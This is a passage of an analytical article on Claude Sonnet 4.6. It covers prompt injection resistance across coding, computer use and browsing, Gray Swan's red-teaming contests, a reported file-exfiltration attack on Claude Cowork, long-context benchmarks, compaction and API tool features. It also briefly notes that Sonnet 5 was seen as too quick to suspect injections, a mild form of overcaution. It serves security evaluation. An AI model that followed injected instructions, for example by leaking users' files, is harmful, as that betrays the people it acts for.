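| Opus 4.6 | On or off | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | On | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 87.5% | 25.0% |

The percentages fit a test with 40 goals, the number that the Sonnet 5 system card gives for Anthropic's coding test. If February's test had the same number, Shade reached 35 goals against Sonnet 4.5 without thinking or safeguards, and three against Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 without safeguards also did better than Sonnet 4.5 with them.

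In June, Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 again, using an attacker trained on a newer set of models. Without safeguards, the attacker reached 36 of the 40 goals with thinking on and all 40 with thinking off. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models the attacker had trained on, so Anthropic expected a high success rate and warns against comparing it directly with the rates for newer models. Still, the result shows that the February attacker had missed many weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to attack than its predecessor, but someone who studied it specifically could still get past its defenses.

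### Computer use

In February, Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in computer use, where the model works from screenshots, than in coding. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded and the share of goals reached within 200 attempts.

| Model | Extended thinking | Single attempts | Goals | Single attempts, with safeguards | Goals, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | On | 12.0% | 42.9% | 8.0% | 50.0% |
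| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 14.4% | 64.3% | 8.6% | 50.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | On | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 20.0% | 85.7% | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | On | 41.8% | 92.9% | 25.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 19.0% | 92.9% | 12.8% | 71.4% |

Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 4.6 in every column. Its improvement over Sonnet 4.5 can fairly be called "major" with thinking on, but the word somewhat overstates the improvement with thinking off. The success rate of single attempts fell by more than two thirds with thinking on, from 41.8% to 12.0%, but by only about a quarter with it off, from 19.0% to 14.4%. Thinking made Sonnet 4.5 more than twice as vulnerable to a single attempt, which was unusual, and part of the larger improvement comes from Sonnet 4.6 no longer having this problem.

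The rates also depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade because the old one had stopped working on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Against Opus 4.6 without thinking or safeguards, the old version achieved 7.14% of the goals and the new one achieved 85.7%.

Anthropic says real attacks would probably succeed less often, because the test scenarios are simplified and the model always comes across the hidden instruction. Real attackers also rarely know exactly how their target is set up, and may attract attention if they try 200 times. These are good reasons not to read 12% as the risk of opening a random email, but they are less reassuring for a company that attackers have specifically targeted.

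### Why 200 attempts often weren't enough

If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, Sonnet 4.6 would almost certainly have failed on every goal. The chance of resisting 200 such attempts in a row is

0.88^200 ≈ 0.000000000008,

or about eight in a trillion. Yet with thinking on, the attacker never reached 57.1% of the goals. Sonnet 4.6's weaknesses must therefore have been concentrated in some goals, while others were much harder to reach.

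The February card doesn't give the number of goals, but it was probably 14, since the percentages are all whole numbers of fourteenths. For example, 42.9% is 6/14 and 64.3% is 9/14. The Sonnet 5 card supports this inference, as it describes a computer use test with 14 cases and lists the same 12.0% and 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6 next to "6/14" and "9/14".

The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 goals, or 2,800 in total. If 12.0% succeeded, that is 336 successes, all on the same six goals. Attempts at those six succeeded 28% of the time on average, while all 1,600 attempts at the other eight failed.

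The other eight goals may still have been within reach. Even if 1.5% of attempts at a goal would succeed in the long run, 200 attempts would all fail about one time in 20. The attempts also weren't fully independent, because Shade builds on what it has already tried. It may get better over time, or spend many attempts on variations of an idea that doesn't work.

The number of goals also helps explain an odd result in the table. With thinking on, the safeguards appear to raise the share of goals reached from 42.9% to 50.0%. That is a difference of one goal, seven instead of six, while the number of successful attempts fell by a third, to about 224. The extra goal could easily be luck, because an attack that works once in 200 attempts on average would reach its goal in only 63% of 200-attempt runs.

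But luck may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic's June figures for Sonnet 4.6 with thinking and safeguards show fewer successful attempts (6.21%) but nine goals reached. The safeguards clearly made a single attack less likely to work, but their effect against someone who could try 200 times is less certain. With thinking off, the attacker reached nine goals without safeguards. With safeguards, the number was seven in February and 11 in June.

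Anthropic's figures don't show which six goals the attacker reached. A developer who knew could have the agent's program block those actions or require the user's approval for them.

### Web browsing

Browsers expose an agent to more untrusted text than most programs do. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic explains that any page, advertisement or embedded document can contain an injection, and that an agent that follows one can take many actions, such as filling in forms or downloading files.

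Anthropic's February test had 389 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards and with thinking on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 211 scenarios (54.24%) against Sonnet 4.5 and in five (1.29%) against Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in eight against Opus 4.6, so the two newer models were about equally resistant.

Users of Anthropic's own products probably noticed less of a change, because the safeguards already stopped most attacks. With the updated safeguards and thinking off, the attacker succeeded in eight scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and two against Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported that in an earlier version of the test, which allowed up to 100 attempts per scenario, improved safeguards cut the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%.

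Anthropic's newer browser test was harder, and again the results were very different. Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) in 129 environments kept out of training. It selected environments in which the model was certain to see the attack. In the June results, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on, and at least one attempt succeeded in 98 of the 129 environments. With safeguards, these figures fell to 1.16% and seven environments.

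Sonnet 4.6's 1.29% in February depended partly on the attacker's skill, and the model had not become less secure by June. It did improve on Sonnet 4.5 in the same test, but a developer who took 1.29% as its general risk in a browser would have been badly wrong. This matters most to companies that use the API without safeguards.

As in computer use, some targets were much harder than others. Sonnet 4.6 resisted all ten attempts in 31 environments. If every attempt had an independent 50.7% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed 99.9% of the time.

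### Gray Swan's tests with human attackers

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark tests agents that use tools, such as programs for looking up data or making payments. The company developed it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Thousands of people competed to attack AI models, and Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several of them. It then measured an attacker's chance of success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in 19 scenarios.

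Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 was significantly better than Sonnet 4.5 on ART and comparable to Opus 4.6, but gives Sonnet 4.6's results only in a chart. For Opus 4.6, the chance of success within 100 attempts was 14.8% without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Anthropic was still investigating why thinking made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable, but the investigation was limited because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret. The secrecy also makes ART more credible than Anthropic's internal tests, because Anthropic can't train its models on the scenarios. "Major improvement" seems plausible here too, but a one-in-seven chance of success within 100 attempts is still high.

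The Sonnet 5 card describes a later contest in which Gray Swan offered prizes for successful attacks on models whose names it kept hidden. Over one week, 1.41% of attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, compared with 3.08% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's models ran without its additional safeguards, while the other companies' models had whatever protection they normally come with.

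Attackers succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 most often in coding (3.3%) and least often in computer use (0.45%), the reverse of the order in the February results. Each setting had only three or four scenarios, which is too few to show that computer use was safer. Still, the reversal makes it risky to conclude from the February results that coding is the safe setting.

### What security writers made of the figures

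Most of the outside commentary was about Opus 4.6, whose system card contained the same tests. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for publishing attack success rates by setting and by number of attempts, which neither OpenAI nor Google had done for their latest models. It concluded that agents were strongest in narrow, constrained settings and weakest in broad, autonomous ones. It also advised companies to limit what an agent can access and to require human approval for risky actions. Given the results of Gray Swan's contest, the advice is sounder than the conclusion.

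The article also mentions that researchers at the security company PromptArmor used prompt injection to extract confidential files from Claude Cowork days after its launch. The attack worked with both a Haiku model and Opus 4.5. This was before the release of Sonnet 4.6, but it shows that such attacks could work on a real Anthropic product, not just in simplified tests.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told VentureBeat that companies can optimise agents for speed, intelligence or security, but not all three. The results for Sonnet 4.6 only partly fit this claim. Extended thinking, which takes time, made the model harder to attack in coding and computer use but had practically no effect in the February browser test.

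SuperAlign, a website on AI security, drew a blunter conclusion from the Opus 4.6 figures, advising readers to assume that an agent will eventually follow a malicious instruction if the attacker is patient and the instruction looks legitimate. This is a sensible rule for designing a system, but it is too simple as a description of Sonnet 4.6, because on eight of the 14 computer use goals the attacker still failed after 200 attempts.

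In its later article on Opus 4.8, VentureBeat warned against ranking companies by their published figures. OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors, while Anthropic had measured how often new attacks succeeded in a browser. The article argued that Anthropic's high attack success rates reflected more thorough testing rather than a weaker model. This is probably at least partly right, because Anthropic's models did better than GPT-5.5 when Gray Swan's contestants attacked both.

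### Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5

Sonnet 5 was much harder to attack. The table compares the two models in the June tests, with thinking on and without safeguards.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, goals reached | 36 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Computer use, goals reached | 6 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browser, environments with a successful attack | 98 of 129 | 9 of 129 |
| Gray Swan's contest, successful attacks | 1.41% | 0.19% |

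The coding comparison overstates Sonnet 5's advantage, since Anthropic had trained the attacker on Sonnet 4.6. The browser result is more impressive. In computer use, the attacker reached only two fewer goals against Sonnet 5, though its success rate per attempt fell from 12.0% to 2.25%. However, some Anthropic employees who tried Sonnet 5 before its release found it too quick to suspect an injection.

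With safeguards, none of the browser attacks worked on Sonnet 5. Opus 5 later achieved the same result in Anthropic's own software, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The word "solved" calls for caution because Sonnet 4.6's near-perfect browser result without safeguards did not hold up when Anthropic tried better attacks. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

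Anthropic's Transparency Hub summary of Sonnet 5.5 contains no prompt injection results, but the summary of Haiku 5.5 gives figures for the larger and smaller models of the same generation, from a newer Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Opus 5.5 and 7.1% against Haiku 5.5, compared with 83.2% against the older Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5.5 may well fall between the two newer models, though this is a guess. Haiku 5.5 is still weakest in computer use, where the attack success rate was 24.4%, compared with 0.2% in coding.

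## The one-million-token context window

An agent that reads emails, web pages and files fills its context window as it works. Some developers could use a beta feature to raise Sonnet 4.6's limit from the default 200,000 tokens to a million. The model handled long texts far better than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it still did much worse near the million-token limit than at a quarter of that length.

### What a million tokens holds

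A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or roughly ten full-length novels, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing*. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the window could hold entire codebases, lengthy contracts or dozens of research papers. The number of papers depends on the format. On its price page, Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a paper takes 125,000 tokens, so only eight would fit. An 8,000-word paper in plain text takes about 11,000 tokens, so about 90 would fit. The model's thinking and answer also have to fit in the window, so the documents can't fill it completely.

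The API accepts text that fits in the context window, but the model may not use it well. Suppose a company submits 300 supplier contracts and asks which ones it can end with 30 days' notice. The model has to find the right clause in each contract without confusing contracts that are nearly identical. It also has to notice if an amendment hundreds of pages later changes the notice period. If it misses the amendment, the company gets a wrong answer without an error message.

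Older tests of long context mostly checked whether a model could find one odd sentence, the "needle in a haystack", in a long text. Finding one sentence is much easier than what the company needs. In figures the website CodingFleet compiled from several sources, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think found a single needle in a million tokens 99% of the time but scored 26.3% on the harder test described next.

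### Finding the fourth poem, and following links

MRCR v2 ("multi-round co-reference resolution") tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. OpenAI published the version that Anthropic used. The model gets a long conversation in which a user has asked for many short texts, and eight of the requests are the same. For example, the user may have asked for a poem about otters eight times, with stories about trains and emails about holidays in between. In the last message, the user asks for the fourth poem about otters. Searching for "otter" would turn up all eight poems, so the model also has to work out which came fourth.

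The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the correct text, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that nine out of ten answers were right. A model that copied one of the eight poems at random would score at least 12.5%.

GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links. It fills the context window with a network of nodes, whose names are meaningless strings of digits and letters, and the links between them. A tiny version might look like this:

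A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, E → F

To find the nodes two steps away from A, the model first has to find B and C, then follow the links from each to D and E. This is called breadth-first search, because it covers every node at one distance before going further. If the model misses a link early on, it can also miss every node behind it. GraphWalks also has an easier type of question, in which the model only has to find a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it.

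GraphWalks uses the F1 score, which counts both missing and wrong nodes against the model. If the correct nodes are D and E but the model gives only D, everything it named is right (a precision of 1), but it found only half of the answer (a recall of 0.5). The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 67%.

### The results

The table gives the scores from Anthropic's system card, with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens.

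| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 256K | 90.6% | 91.9% | 10.8% |
| MRCR v2, 1M | 65.1% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search, 1M | 68.4% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| The same, only problems within the API's limit | 72.8% | 61.5% | 44.9% |
| GraphWalks, parents, only problems within the API's limit | 96.9% | 95.1% | 81.0% |

In the 256K version of MRCR, the prompts have between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Sonnet 4.6 scored close to Opus 4.6, while Sonnet 4.5 did no better than choosing at random among the eight texts. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the longer version, which should be harder, but both of its scores are so low that it's safest to conclude only that it could barely do the task.

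The prompts in the 1M version have between 524,000 and 1,024,000 tokens. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 25 points lower on it than on the shorter version, and Opus 4.6 scored about 14 points lower. More thinking didn't solve the problem, since Sonnet scored 65.8% at max effort.

Anthropic's launch claim that Sonnet 4.6 "reasons effectively across all that context" is therefore too strong. It fairly describes the improvement over Sonnet 4.5, but a user who fills most of the window can expect the model to pick the wrong version of something fairly often.

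Anthropic compared these scores with those of other companies' models, mostly using results from Context Arena, an independent website. On the 256K version, GPT-5.2 scored 63.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 58.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 45.4%. On the 1M version, Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 has no score because its window holds only 400,000 tokens. Anthropic tested its own models, which could have raised their scores slightly. OpenAI, for instance, reports 70.0% for GPT-5.2, six points more than Context Arena measured. Sonnet 4.6 would still lead OpenAI's figure by about 20 points.

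### Why the order changed between the tests

Opus 4.6 was better at finding the right copy in a very long conversation, and Sonnet 4.6 was much better at following links. Handling long context takes more than one skill, and a model's score on one of these tests poorly predicts its score on the other.

Both models answered the parents questions almost perfectly in the shorter problems, so Opus 4.6 could look up a link. It fell behind when it had to look up many links in order and keep track of the results. Sonnet 4.6 may do better because it writes more reasoning, as its high token use in other tests suggests. At max effort, its score in breadth-first search rose to 73.8%, while that of Opus 4.6 fell to 38.7%. But this explanation is a guess, and the system card doesn't give the number of tokens each model used.

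The difference between the models also grew with length. The 1M version of breadth-first search consists of 100 problems with about 256,000 tokens and 100 with about 1,024,000. If the overall score is a simple average, the scores on the longer half can be worked out from the table:

- Sonnet 4.6: 2 × 68.4 − 72.8 = 64.0%
- Opus 4.6: 2 × 41.2 − 61.5 = 20.9%
- Sonnet 4.5: 2 × 25.6 − 44.9 = 6.3%

Sonnet 4.6 lost about nine points on the longer problems, and Opus 4.6 lost about 40. According to a caption in The Decoder, Opus 4.6 showed almost no drop on this test even at full length, but that description fits Sonnet 4.6 much better.

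The results suggest that developers try Opus 4.6 first for finding one version of a clause among many, and Sonnet 4.6 first for tracing which parts of a large program depend on each other. Real programs have meaningful names, which make them easier to follow than GraphWalks in that respect, so it's worth testing both models on the actual code.

### Problems that outsiders couldn't run

Some of the 1M problems were too long for the public API. OpenAI sorted the MRCR problems by length using its own tokenizer, and some of them exceed a million tokens with Claude's. Anthropic ran the overlong problems with an internal setting, so nobody outside the company could repeat the full tests.

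The system card also gives MRCR results for the problems that do fit. Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.3% on 54 problems with the 64,000-token thinking budget, and 77.8% on 29 problems at max effort. Fewer problems probably fit at max effort because thinking takes up more room. The two scores come from different sets of problems, and their standard errors could be as large as six and eight points, so they don't show that more thinking helps. Both are higher than the 65.1% on the full set, perhaps because the problems that fit are shorter.

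Half of the GraphWalks problems exceeded the one-million-token limit. On the other half, Sonnet 4.6 led Opus 4.6 by 11 points in breadth-first search, compared with 27 on the full set. Most of its lead on the full set therefore came from problems too long for any customer to submit. A customer with 900,000 tokens of text might see a similar advantage, but these results can't confirm it.

### Who had the beta, and what it cost

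Anthropic first offered the million-token window in August 2025, for Sonnet 4. Willison (2025) reported that it was then restricted to customers in "tier 4", who had bought at least $400 in API credits, and those with custom usage limits. These customers also had to add a line to each request to switch the window on. Anthropic still listed the tier restriction in October 2025. A price guide by the billing company Metronome lists the restriction for "Sonnet 4.x", so it probably applied to Sonnet 4.6 too.

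Long requests also cost more per token. For Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic charged $6 per million input tokens and $22.50 per million output tokens when a request had more than 200,000 input tokens. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 appear to have been the same. The Decoder reported a surcharge of up to 100% on the 4.6 models, and AI Productivity reported rates of roughly twice the standard price for input and one and a half times for output.

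The higher rates applied to the whole request, not just the part above the threshold. A request with 200,000 input tokens cost 60 cents, and one more token raised the price to $1.20.

The surcharge ended on 13 March 2026, when the million-token window became generally available for both 4.6 models. For 900,000 input tokens on Sonnet 4.6, the change was:

- Before: 900,000 × $6 ÷ 1,000,000 = $5.40
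- After: 900,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.70

A 5,000-token answer to such a request fell from about 11 cents to 7.5 cents, so nearly all of the saving was on input.

In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, Willison (2026) was surprised that there was no surcharge for long prompts. Google charged more for prompts above 200,000 tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI did so above 272,000 on GPT-5.4.

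Developers no longer had to switch on the beta, and the limit on images or PDF pages rose from 100 to 600 per request. In Claude Code, the larger window came with Opus 4.6 on the more expensive plans, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The post doesn't mention Pro subscribers. AI Productivity reported that free users of the chat app also got the million-token window with Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's post doesn't support this.

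Even at the standard price, long conversations could be expensive. Twenty questions about the same 900,000 tokens would cost $54 in input alone, because Anthropic bills for the whole text each time. Anthropic offers a discount for rereading recently stored text. Storing the text with the first question would cost $3.38, and each of the 19 later readings would cost 27 cents. The total would be about $8.50, provided the user doesn't wait more than five minutes between questions.

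### How compaction works, and what it loses

Context compaction takes the opposite approach, replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary. It was in beta on the API when Sonnet 4.6 came out. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes four steps:

1. The API detects that the input has passed a set threshold, by default 150,000 tokens. Developers can lower it to 50,000.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far. The standard instructions ask for anything that would help it continue, such as the current state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned.
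3. The API puts the summary into a special block.
4. The model continues from the summary. On later requests, the API drops everything that came before the block.

A developer who turns on compaction with the default threshold will use little of the larger window, because the model starts summarising at 150,000 tokens. To benefit from the million-token window, the developer has to raise the threshold.

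The summary can leave out something that turns out to matter. Suppose an agent has read 40 contracts, and its summary records that most of them have a notice period of 30 days. If the user then asks about the one contract with 45 days, the agent has to read the contracts again, or it may answer wrongly. A summary can also lose exact wording. If it mentions "eight poems about otters" without including them, the model can't reproduce the fourth one, however well it recalls long texts. In a very long task, the model may have to summarise a conversation that already begins with a summary, so it can lose more detail each time.

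Anthropic quotes a customer who described this problem in Claude Code. A search through logs, databases and source code could use more than 100,000 tokens. Compaction then removed details and left the developer "debugging in circles". Another customer raised its Opus window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. That is plausible if the agent no longer had to look up lost information again.

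Developers can reduce these losses by replacing the standard instructions with their own, for instance telling the model to preserve code snippets and variable names. They can also have the API pause after the summary so their program can restore the most recent messages word for word.

When it made the larger window generally available, Anthropic wrote that long tasks no longer needed "lossy summarization." But *Compaction overview*, part of its technical documentation, recommends keeping the active context small because answer quality declines as a conversation grows. The MRCR results support the documentation. The larger window is better when details matter and the text has to stay intact, while compaction is better when most of the old material is no longer useful. Tasks that exceed a million tokens need compaction regardless. A single run in Anthropic's web-search tests, for example,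 could use up to 10 million.

### Later models

Newer models have not always been better with long texts. Opus 4.7 kept the million-token window but scored lower than Opus 4.6 on MRCR. According to the website All Things How, which cites the Opus 4.7 system card, Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% at 256K and 32.2% at 1M, down from 91.9% and 78.3% for Opus 4.6. By these figures, Sonnet 4.6 also scored far higher on the test than Opus 4.7, which was released after it.

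CodingFleet lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 74.0% on MRCR at a million tokens, above Sonnet 4.6. It ranks GPT-5.5 first on GraphWalks' breadth-first search with 45.4%, but its table omits Sonnet 4.6, which scored 68.4%. Anthropic made some changes to GraphWalks, so the GraphWalks scores are only roughly comparable.

Sonnet 5.5, the current model, has a million-token window with no surcharge, but it holds less text than Sonnet 4.6's because newer Claude models split text into more tokens. MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* puts the capacity of Sonnet 5.5's window at about 555,000 words, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives the same figure for Sonnet 5. The figure equals 750,000 divided by 1.35, so it seems to be based on the largest increase Anthropic mentions, and some texts will need fewer tokens than that implies. In the worst case, an archive of 700,000 words would fit in Sonnet 4.6's window but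 take about 1.26 million tokens on Sonnet 5.5.

It is unclear whether the newer Sonnet models are better at using long texts. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 has no section on long context, unlike the card for Sonnet 4.6. Given what happened with Opus 4.7, developers who rely on Sonnet 4.6 for very long documents should test a newer model on those documents before switching.

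## Web search and tool updates on the API

On the day it released Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic introduced web search tools that keep much of the unneeded text out of the context window, whereas compaction shortens a conversation after it has filled up. Anthropic also took five other developer features out of beta that day.

### Filtering search results with code

With the older tools, the model sends a query and the API puts all the results into the context window. The model can then fetch whole web pages, including their menus and layout code, and has to find the useful parts itself. All of this text adds to the input cost.

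With the new tools, the model writes a short program that runs the search and picks out the relevant parts of the results. The API runs the program in an isolated environment, and only what the program prints enters the context window. Suppose a user asks which of ten museums are open on Mondays. The program could fetch ten pages and print only the lines that contain the word "Monday". The model would have much less to read, but the filter would drop the answer for a museum that lists its hours as "Tuesday to Sunday". The model would then have to notice that the museum was missing and look again.

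Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) gives results for two tests. Each BrowseComp question has a single answer, chosen to be hard to find online. DeepSearchQA questions require complete lists of answers, and the test uses the F1 score, as GraphWalks does.

| Test | Model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
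| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSearchQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepSearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic summarises this as an average improvement of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. The 11% is the average gain in percentage points: (13.3 + 16.3 + 6.8 + 7.5) ÷ 4 ≈ 11. Relative to its starting scores, Sonnet 4.6 improved by 40% on BrowseComp and 13% on DeepSearchQA.

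Filtering can reduce input and still raise the bill, because the model has to write the filtering code and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. When Anthropic weighted the tokens by price, filtering made Sonnet 4.6 cheaper on both tests and Opus 4.6 more expensive. Anthropic's *Web search tool* also lists a fee of $10 per 1,000 searches, which filtering doesn't reduce. At that rate, one search costs as much as about 3,300 input tokens on Sonnet 4.6.

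### The five features that left beta

Most of these features concern tools, which are functions in a developer's program that a model can call, such as one that looks up an order. The developer writes a definition for each tool, giving its name, purpose and accepted inputs.

| Feature | Problem | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Long calculations and large data files are hard to handle by reading alone | Code the model writes, and any files the developer uploads | Printed results, error messages, and files such as charts |
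| Memory | The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next | The model's requests to read or change files in a memory folder | Notes the model can read in later conversations |
| Programmatic tool calling | Every tool result takes up space in the context window | A script by the model that calls the tools | Only what the script prints |
| Tool search | Many definitions take up space and make it harder to choose the right tool | A search pattern or a description of what the model needs | The definitions of a few matching tools |
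| Tool-use examples | A definition lists the permitted inputs but not how a company fills them in | Sample calls that the developer adds to the definition | Tool calls that follow the company's conventions |

Code execution runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container without internet access, so the model can use only the software already installed there. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, it costs nothing extra when a request includes the new search or fetch tools. Otherwise an organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month and pays five cents an hour after that.

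Memory files, by contrast, stay on the developer's storage. In an example from Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a user asks for help with a customer's complaint. The model lists the files in its memory folder and opens the customer service guidelines, which include addressing customers by their first name. Anthropic suggests combining memory with compaction, so that important details remain available even if the summary omits them. The developer's program has to reject requests for files outside the memory folder, or the model could read or delete other data.

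Tool search matters most to companies that connect many services. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five services, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. At Sonnet 4.6's list price, that is 16.5 cents per request. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the typical reduction at over 85%, which would bring the cost below 2.5 cents. (Anthropic's discount for recently stored text would make both figures smaller.)

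A shorter list also makes it easier for the model to pick the right tool. Anthropic warns that accuracy declines once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The tests predate Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.5, the better model, gained less than Opus 4, so Sonnet 4.6 probably would have too.

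Tool-use examples are meant to prevent mistakes when the model fills in a tool call. For instance, the definition of a tool that creates support tickets may require a due date as text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Adding a few completed tickets shows the model which format to use, and that critical bugs need a contact person while minor requests don't. In Anthropic's internal tests, such examples raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. They also make the definitions longer, which wastes tokens if the tool is simple.

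### An expense check with and without programmatic calling

*Programmatic tool calling (PTC)* (Navid, 2025) works through an example with invented data. The model has to find out which of eight engineers exceeded their quarterly travel budget of $5,000, counting only approved travel expenses. It has one tool that lists the team, one that returns a person's expenses, and one that checks whether someone has a special budget.

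Without programmatic calling, the model first fetched the team list and then the eight expense reports. The reports included unneeded details, such as links to receipts, and brought the input to about 52,000 tokens. The model then checked for special budgets, which meant sending the same reports again.

With programmatic calling, the model wrote a script that fetched the reports and added up the approved travel expenses. The script paused at each tool call until the developer's program supplied the data, which never entered the context window. The first script printed three people's names and totals, and a second script checked their budgets.

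| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, input and output | 110,473 | 15,919 |
| Cost at Sonnet 4.6's list price | 35 cents | 6.5 cents |
| Time | 35.4 seconds | 34.9 seconds |
| Alice Chen's travel expenses | $6,753.62 | $9,177.88 |

Both methods produced the same three names, but their totals for Alice Chen differed by $2,424.26. Navid doesn't comment on the difference. The ten amounts the model listed for her without the script add up to $6,753.62, so its arithmetic was correct and it probably missed some of her expenses. That is easy to do when reading hundreds of entries, and it would have changed the result if her real total had been closer to the limit.

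The example illustrates the method but provides little evidence about Sonnet 4.6 itself. The code specifies Sonnet 4.6 as the model, but the timestamps in the output are from 24 November 2025, almost three months before its release. The example is also a single run on a task well suited to programmatic calling.

Other tasks benefit less. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the feature cut billed input by about 38% on a project management test with 75 tools, without affecting accuracy. On τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in which the model makes only one or two tool calls per turn, the feature left scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%. A script saves little if the model has to consider each result before deciding what to do next. Scripts also can't operate a computer's screen or call tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector, which links a model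 to outside services.

### What developers had to change

To get search filtering, developers switching a program from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 also had to name the new version of the search or fetch tool in their requests. Filtering was then on by default.

Some customers had good reason to turn filtered search off. Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement, under which it doesn't keep a customer's data after answering, covers ordinary web search but not filtered search. Filtered search is also ineligible for Anthropic's arrangements under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data.

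Filtering can also cause mix-ups in a program that already has its own tool for running commands, because the model then has two separate computers. The model may look on one for a file it saved on the other. Anthropic recommends explaining the difference in the system prompt.

Developers also lost prefilling, which let them write the beginning of the model's answer. For example, a developer who needed structured data could start the answer with an opening brace, and the model would continue with the data instead of an introduction. With Sonnet 4.6, developers had to ask for the format in the instructions or use structured outputs, a feature that makes the answer follow a specified format. Tools with this kind of strict format don't work with programmatic calling.

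### Using outside services: MCP-Atlas

MCP-Atlas tests how well a model uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. The model has to find the right tools, call them correctly, recover from errors and combine the results from several services.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3%, compared with 43.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 60.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 54.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic doesn't mention using tool search or programmatic calling on this test, so most of the improvement over Sonnet 4.5 probably came from the model itself.

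Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 at max effort (59.5%), but Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort, slightly above the 62.3% from Opus 4.5 that Anthropic describes as the top score. The four results are close enough that a customer would have little reason to pay more for Opus on this kind of work.

### Searching for longer, and with several agents

Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp scores in the system card are much higher than those in Anthropic's test of filtering, because Anthropic let the model work for longer. The model used programmatic tool calling, and compaction summarised its work whenever the context reached 50,000 tokens. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and the last column of the table converts the scores into numbers of questions.

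| Set-up | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, up to 1 million tokens | 64.7% | 819 |
| One agent, up to 3 million tokens | 69.7% | 882 |
| One agent, up to 10 million tokens | 74.0% | 937 |
| Several agents | 82.1% | 1,039 |

Each time Anthropic roughly tripled the token limit, the score rose by four to five points. Ten million tokens would cost at least $30 at Sonnet 4.6's list price, before any discount for stored text. Easy questions use far fewer tokens than the limit allows, but gaining the last few points is expensive. Anthropic turned thinking off for these runs because Sonnet 4.6 did better without it.

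In the version with several agents, the coordinating agent can't search and only assigns parts of the question to other agents, which each have their own 200,000-token context window and report back. This setup added eight points, but Anthropic doesn't give the total number of tokens used, so it is unclear whether dividing the work was more efficient or just allowed more searching.

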